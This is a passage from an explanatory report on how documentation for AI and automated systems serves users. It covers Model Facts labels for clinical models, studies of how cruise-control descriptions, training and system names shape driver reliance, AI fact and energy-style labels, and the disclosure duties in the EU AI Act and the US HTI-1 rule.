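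Crisan and colleagues also cite research in which public audits reduced bias in the targeted companies' products, compared with those of other companies. This shows that outside scrutiny can improve a product for people who read nothing about it. But auditors can test a product themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model card would have the same effect.

The reply is a convincing argument for publishing model cards, and even a long technical card can be worthwhile, since an auditor needs details that would overwhelm a user. It is a less convincing argument against writing something else for users. Auditors and buyers usually judge a whole system, but the moderator has to judge one review, and a tool that deserves approval overall can still be wrong about reviews with four exclamation marks.

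Other readers, such as experts and designers, can pass on only what a card contains. Experts can cope with jargon, but if two-thirds of cards omit the uses to avoid, they will often have to find them some other way. A designer could turn Anthropic's example of invented test results into a useful warning for programmers, but couldn't write "wrong on 30% of questions about tax law" from a net score that combines 41 topics. To make that kind of warning possible, the developer would have to publish error rates for kinds of questions that users can recognize, and update them with each version.

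## Labels, manuals and instructions written for users

Readers of a system card have to find the few sentences that matter to them, but labels, manuals and instructions can be organized around the decision that one kind of reader has to make. Most research on these documents comes from medicine and driving.

### A one-page label for clinicians

A team at Duke University built a model that estimates, at admission, a patient's risk of dying during the hospital stay. The team wanted doctors to use it to start early conversations about goals of care and palliative care. During planning, somebody asked whether the hospital could also use it to decide who should go to intensive care.

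*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) explains how an earlier model could have harmed patients. It rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The scores were low because hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care, where they got better treatment, not because asthma protected them. A doctor who skipped intensive care because of a low score would have withheld the treatment that made the score low. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, a paper on the Duke model, describes a one-page fact sheet that warns clinicians not to use the model to prioritize patients for intensive care or to limit care.

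Sendak and colleagues developed this idea into the "Model Facts" label, which imitates the product information on food, drugs and medical devices. Their example covers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It has sections for the model's name, location and version, a summary, how the model calculates risk, test results, uses and directions, warnings, and other information. The warnings tell clinicians not to:

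- use the model in settings where nobody has evaluated it
- use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis
- use it in an intensive care unit without further evaluation
- let it assign treatment automatically.

A nurse can easily apply most of these warnings, because the nurse knows which unit the patient is in and whether the patient has already had sepsis. The warnings give no error rates, but they identify cases in which the clinician should rely on other evidence.

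The label also gives performance figures. Sendak and colleagues think the AUC (how well a model separates two classes of patient) offers "no actionable guidance" to a clinician responding to an alert. The label therefore adds the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are right:

Positive predictive value = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model raises an alert for 30 of them and for 120 of the other 950 patients. Its positive predictive value is 30 ÷ 150, or 20%, so a nurse should expect four out of five alerts to be false. At a hospital with only 10 sepsis patients per 1,000, the same detection and false alarm rates would produce about six correct alerts and 125 false ones. The positive predictive value would fall to about 5%, even though the AUC could stay the same. This is a good reason for Sendak and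 colleagues' rule that every hospital adopting a model needs a new label with local results.

Sendak and colleagues didn't test whether the Model Facts label improves clinicians' decisions. They wrote that its structure needs rigorous testing and that they didn't intend it for immediate adoption. The "drug facts" boxes that helped inspire it had already been tested in several randomized trials. Duke's innovation institute now writes Model Facts sheets for its machine-learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*.

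*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* comes closest to a test. Researchers in the Netherlands interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts, who all saw the same model described in a standard model card, a Model Facts label and a checklist for academic papers. They liked the first page of the Model Facts label most and the model card least. But they still wanted details that would help them compare a patient with the training data, such as how many patients it contained and whom the developers had excluded.

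The AI experts said developers often fill in the warnings too vaguely. One reason is that a developer without a clinical background may not know which limits matter. The interviews show what clinicians want to read, but nobody used the label to make a decision, and everyone saw the three formats in the same order. The researchers also cite a study in which readers didn't understand the table of test results in a Model Facts label.

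Some of the experts wanted the software to enforce the limits by refusing to make predictions for unsuitable patients or by showing a pop-up. The clinicians disagreed about this. Several worried about too many pop-ups, and one argued that doctors should interpret age limits for themselves because some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests. That is a good reason to assess each patient individually, but if the developers tested the model only on people under 70, a doctor can't tell from a patient's fitness whether it is accurate for a 72-year-old.

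### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

Studies of driving have followed people for longer. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep a distance from the car in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over.

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how the first description drivers receive affects them later. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports the experiment in more detail. Fifty-one people drove 56 kilometers of simulated highway three times within six weeks. All of them used the same system, but each group of 17 read a different description of it, about a page long. One description was correct, one left out real problems, and one added problems that never occurred.

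People also worked on a visual task on a screen while driving. Beggiato counted how often they completed it, assuming that drivers who expect trouble will pay less attention to the screen.

| Description | Trust and acceptance | Attention to possible problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grew steadily | Did less of the screen task when problems could arise, without having to meet them first |
| Real problems left out | Fell steadily and did not recover | Cut back on the screen task only after meeting a problem once |
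| False problems added | Started lower, then grew | Already less alert by the second drive, as the false problems faded from memory |

Drivers who read the correct description became careful in the right places, which is what a behavior description should achieve. They also kept trusting the system after it failed, whereas drivers who hadn't expected the failures lost trust. A company that hides a product's weaknesses to win customers may therefore raise their trust only briefly. However, the groups were small, and drivers in the simulator faced no risk of injury.

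By the end, all three groups understood the system in much the same way. Experience had corrected the misunderstandings caused by bad descriptions, but drivers who hadn't read about a real problem had to learn about it by encountering it, which on a real road could mean a collision.

In a second study, 15 people read the owner's manual and then drove a real car with adaptive cruise control along the same route ten times in two months. They tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered while driving. Their trust, acceptance and skill leveled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 kilometers.

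People most need a manual for rare problems. If a problem arises on one drive in 50, about 82% of drivers won't encounter it in their first ten drives (0.98¹⁰). Beggiato recommends periodic reminders on the car's display. Reminders could lose their effect through repetition, as other warnings do, so it might be better to show one only when the conditions that cause the problem are likely.

Beggiato also concludes that, in the long run, the more information people get about potential problems, the better. The experiment is too limited to support this, because it compared three one-page descriptions and didn't test a short list of limitations against a long one. A real car's manual may list dozens of limitations.

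### Limitations or responsibility

Systems that help drivers with steering and speed have many limitations, which is one reason DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, looked for an alternative to listing them. She made two kinds of training video for people who use these systems. One explained situations the systems can't handle, and the other emphasized that the driver remains responsible for the car.

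People then drove in a simulator with a screen task to distract them. An attention monitor reminded everyone to watch the road. Those who had watched the video about responsibility took fewer long glances at the screen task and took control sooner when a potential conflict arose. The video about limitations had no such benefit. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), the journal article on the experiment, also reports further benefits for events the training had covered, so specific content had some value.

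*Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022), an earlier online comparison, found much less difference between the two kinds of training. Both appropriately lowered trust in situations where the systems might not work, and neither was better at improving knowledge or changing how much people intended to rely on the systems. But people who learned about limitations became biased against the systems, and DeGuzman's interviews suggest that such training may put off drivers who have never used them. A list of limitations could therefore cause under-reliance even if it is accurate.

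These results seem to conflict with Beggiato's, since drivers in his experiment used what they had read about limitations. They may have done so because they read about a single system on a single page and soon met the problems it described. In addition, DeGuzman's drivers had an attention monitor, which may have left less for training to improve.

The instruction to watch the road also helps with any failure the driver can see, including kinds the driver doesn't know about. A driver who is looking ahead can notice a stopped truck without knowing that the system is bad at detecting stopped trucks. Watching the road takes little extra time because the driver has to sit there anyway. An equivalent instruction for a chatbot, to check every answer, takes much more time to follow.

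### What a manual can do

An ordinary manual can also improve decisions if people read it. In *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, Merriman, Revell and Plant divided 45 British drivers into three groups. One got only a short spoken description of an automated driving system, another read a nine-page owner's manual, and the third took a course with video clips, questions, feedback and a memory aid. The manual and the course contained the same information.

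Each driver then faced five situations in a simulator and had up to two minutes to decide whether to switch on the automation. Using it was safe in two situations and unsafe in three, which involved potholes, debris and glare. The system always signaled that it was available, so drivers couldn't rely on it to be unavailable in bad conditions.

Drivers who read the manual or took the course made better decisions than those who did neither. Those who took the course found the decisions easier than manual readers did, and understood more fully when the automation was safe. The course took about 45 minutes, and most people finished the manual in about 15.

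It's less clear whether the documents made people more selective or just more cautious. A driver who always refused the automation would get three of the five decisions right, and one who always accepted it would get two. A general warning could therefore also have raised the score, so the safe and unsafe situations need to be scored separately.

The experiment also tested the manual under unusually favorable conditions. Participants read it just before the test, and the researchers asked those who finished early to go back over it. An owner may skim the manual once and encounter glare months later. Even after good training, drivers make many mistakes. In an earlier video-clip test by Merriman and colleagues, 35% to 47% of drivers still wrongly judged the automation safe in each of the five hardest situations after training.

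### Names as descriptions

Many drivers will know a system's name without having read its manual. *What's in a name?*, a telephone survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, asked 2,005 Americans what they thought they could safely do while using systems with various names. For every activity in the survey, a larger share thought it was safe with "Autopilot", Tesla's name, than with any other name. 48% thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 27% for Cadillac's Super Cruise. Yet Cadillac had designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving on certain highways, while Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

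These were opinions about names, mostly from people who had never driven such cars. Owners might correct their misunderstandings with experience, though Beggiato's results suggest that when a description overstates what the car can do, owners find out from the first failure.

Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested clearer names for driving automation systems together with short reminders. About half of their 37 participants saw dashboard displays with marketing-style names, such as "Ultimate Pilot". The others saw names such as "Automated Mode" and a reminder of the driver's role whenever a system switched on. For a system that allows hands-free driving but still needs supervision, the reminder was "Please supervise and correct".

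| Question | Marketing names | Clear names and reminders |
|---|---|---|
| What is your role? | 50% correct | 73% correct |
| Who is doing the driving? | 53% correct | 68% correct |
| How may you behave? | 51% correct | 68% correct |
| Which activities are allowed, such as taking a nap? | 44% correct | 53% correct (difference not significant) |

The improvement was substantial, and largest for the hands-free system that needs supervision, where a mistake would be particularly dangerous. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the names from that of the reminders. Everyone had also just read an explanation of "assisted", "automated" and "autonomous" driving, and the clear names repeated those words. The marketing names were in English, a foreign language for these German participants. Even with the clear displays, people were wrong about allowed activities almost half the time. The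 experiment measured understanding rather than driving, because the researchers designed it as preparation for a study on real roads.

### Colors, fact labels and marks of approval

In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people about labels for AI models that look like the European Union's energy labels for appliances. The labels used colors from green to red to rate two image-recognition models on accuracy, energy use, speed and robustness, and gave each model an overall grade.

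Many people liked the labels. One compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine, and another said the label helped him reach a decision immediately. But one asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" Others didn't understand how the separate ratings produced the overall grade. One thought "robustness" meant that a model rarely hallucinates, when it referred to how well the model handles deliberately altered images. Some didn't notice that the symbols were colored until they saw a second label with different colors.

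Eleven of these 16 readers described themselves as AI engineers or experts, and five had worked with at least one of the researchers. The general public would probably have more trouble.

The question about green is hard to answer because the colors showed how each model compared with others. Like the comparisons in Anthropic's system card, they help a developer choose a model but don't give users the model's error rate. The best available model for identifying mushrooms could be rated green for accuracy and still be wrong one time in five.

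In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked 340 American patients to evaluate written labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The researchers varied eight kinds of information on the labels, including the app's performance, regulatory approval, data privacy and whether a health professional checks the results.

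In one experiment, patients chose between pairs of labels for an app. Regulatory approval, high performance, professional oversight and evidence of an improvement over usual care each made patients 14% to 19% more likely to trust the app and 13% to 18% more likely to accept it. When patients rated labels one at a time, the same information increased their trust in the app and their intention to use it. Details about privacy and how safety problems were managed had less effect.

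Patients responded sensibly to better performance, but the experiments measured only preferences and intentions, because nobody received an alert and had to decide what to do. The labels gave the app's accuracy for people who have the condition and for people who don't. As in the sepsis example, a wearer would also need to know how common the condition is among people like them to work out how likely an alert is to be right.

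In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, some participants expected their clinicians to explain the label, and some said the screen on limitations would prompt them to ask questions. One thought the label could help a person decide whether to consult a clinician at all. The label would be useful for that decision only if it led people who needed a clinician to consult one.

A mark of approval can help people decide whether to use an app, but not which of its alerts to believe. The evidence that such marks raise trust is mixed. Fischer and colleagues cite one study in which labels increased trust in AI and another that found no evidence of an increase. Nearly half of their own interviewees worried that certifiers could be biased, and one mentioned bribery.

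Calling an AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" seems to make little difference. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge driving systems described in the same terms. The choice of word made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the AI for bad outcomes or how confident they felt about driving with it. People in the "trustworthy" group rated the AI as easier to use and more benevolent, but these were two of 13 outcomes. If the tests were independent and the word had no effect, at least two would reach significance about 14% of the time.

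### Information required by law

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to supply instructions for use. The instructions must be clear and cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people and help readers interpret the output. Most ordinary chatbot use falls outside these rules.

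The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for systems such as hiring tools, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

In the United States, a federal rule called HTI-1 set similar requirements for predictive tools in certified health-record software from January 2025. The software had to give users access to plain-language information about each tool, including its intended use, its test results and when to avoid it. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements.

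The Duke Institute for Health Innovation revised *Model Facts* (2025), its label template for clinicians, to include everything the American rule required. The template now has 43 bulleted entries and a table of results for up to six groups of patients. Only six of the entries are warnings. Others, such as who funded the model and how the hospital will monitor its fairness, matter more to the committee that approves a tool than to a nurse responding to an alert.

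The table compares the main requirements with the experimental evidence.

| Information | EU instructions for use | Duke's template for the US rule | What people did with such information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Required, with the measure used | AUC, sensitivity and positive predictive value | A high figure made people follow an AI more, whether it was right or wrong |
| Where the system may fail | Known or foreseeable circumstances | "Inappropriate settings" and "Discontinue use if" | Drivers became careful in the right places, but forgot problems they never met |
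| Accuracy for particular groups | Required where appropriate | Separate results for different groups of patients | A figure beside the case helped with woodpeckers but not with fake reviews |
| The person's role | Measures for human oversight | Whether the model informs, augments or replaces judgment | Training on responsibility improved driving |

Both sets of rules require a kind of information that has sometimes helped people, especially information about where a system fails. Whether it helps in practice depends on how specific the provider is. For example, "Performance may vary with image quality" names a factor that affects accuracy but tells a radiologist little about what to do.

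Instructions may also fail to reach the people who work with the system. Article 13 addresses them to "deployers", the organizations or professionals that use a system in their work. A hospital could receive excellent instructions that its radiologists never see. It could also show the most important limits in short notes beside the scans they apply to, much as Cabrera and colleagues did with photographs of birds, but Article 13 does not require this.

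It also doesn't require providers to test whether readers can use the instructions. European law is stricter about the leaflet in a box of medicine, which must reflect consultations with patients to make sure it is legible, clear and easy to use.
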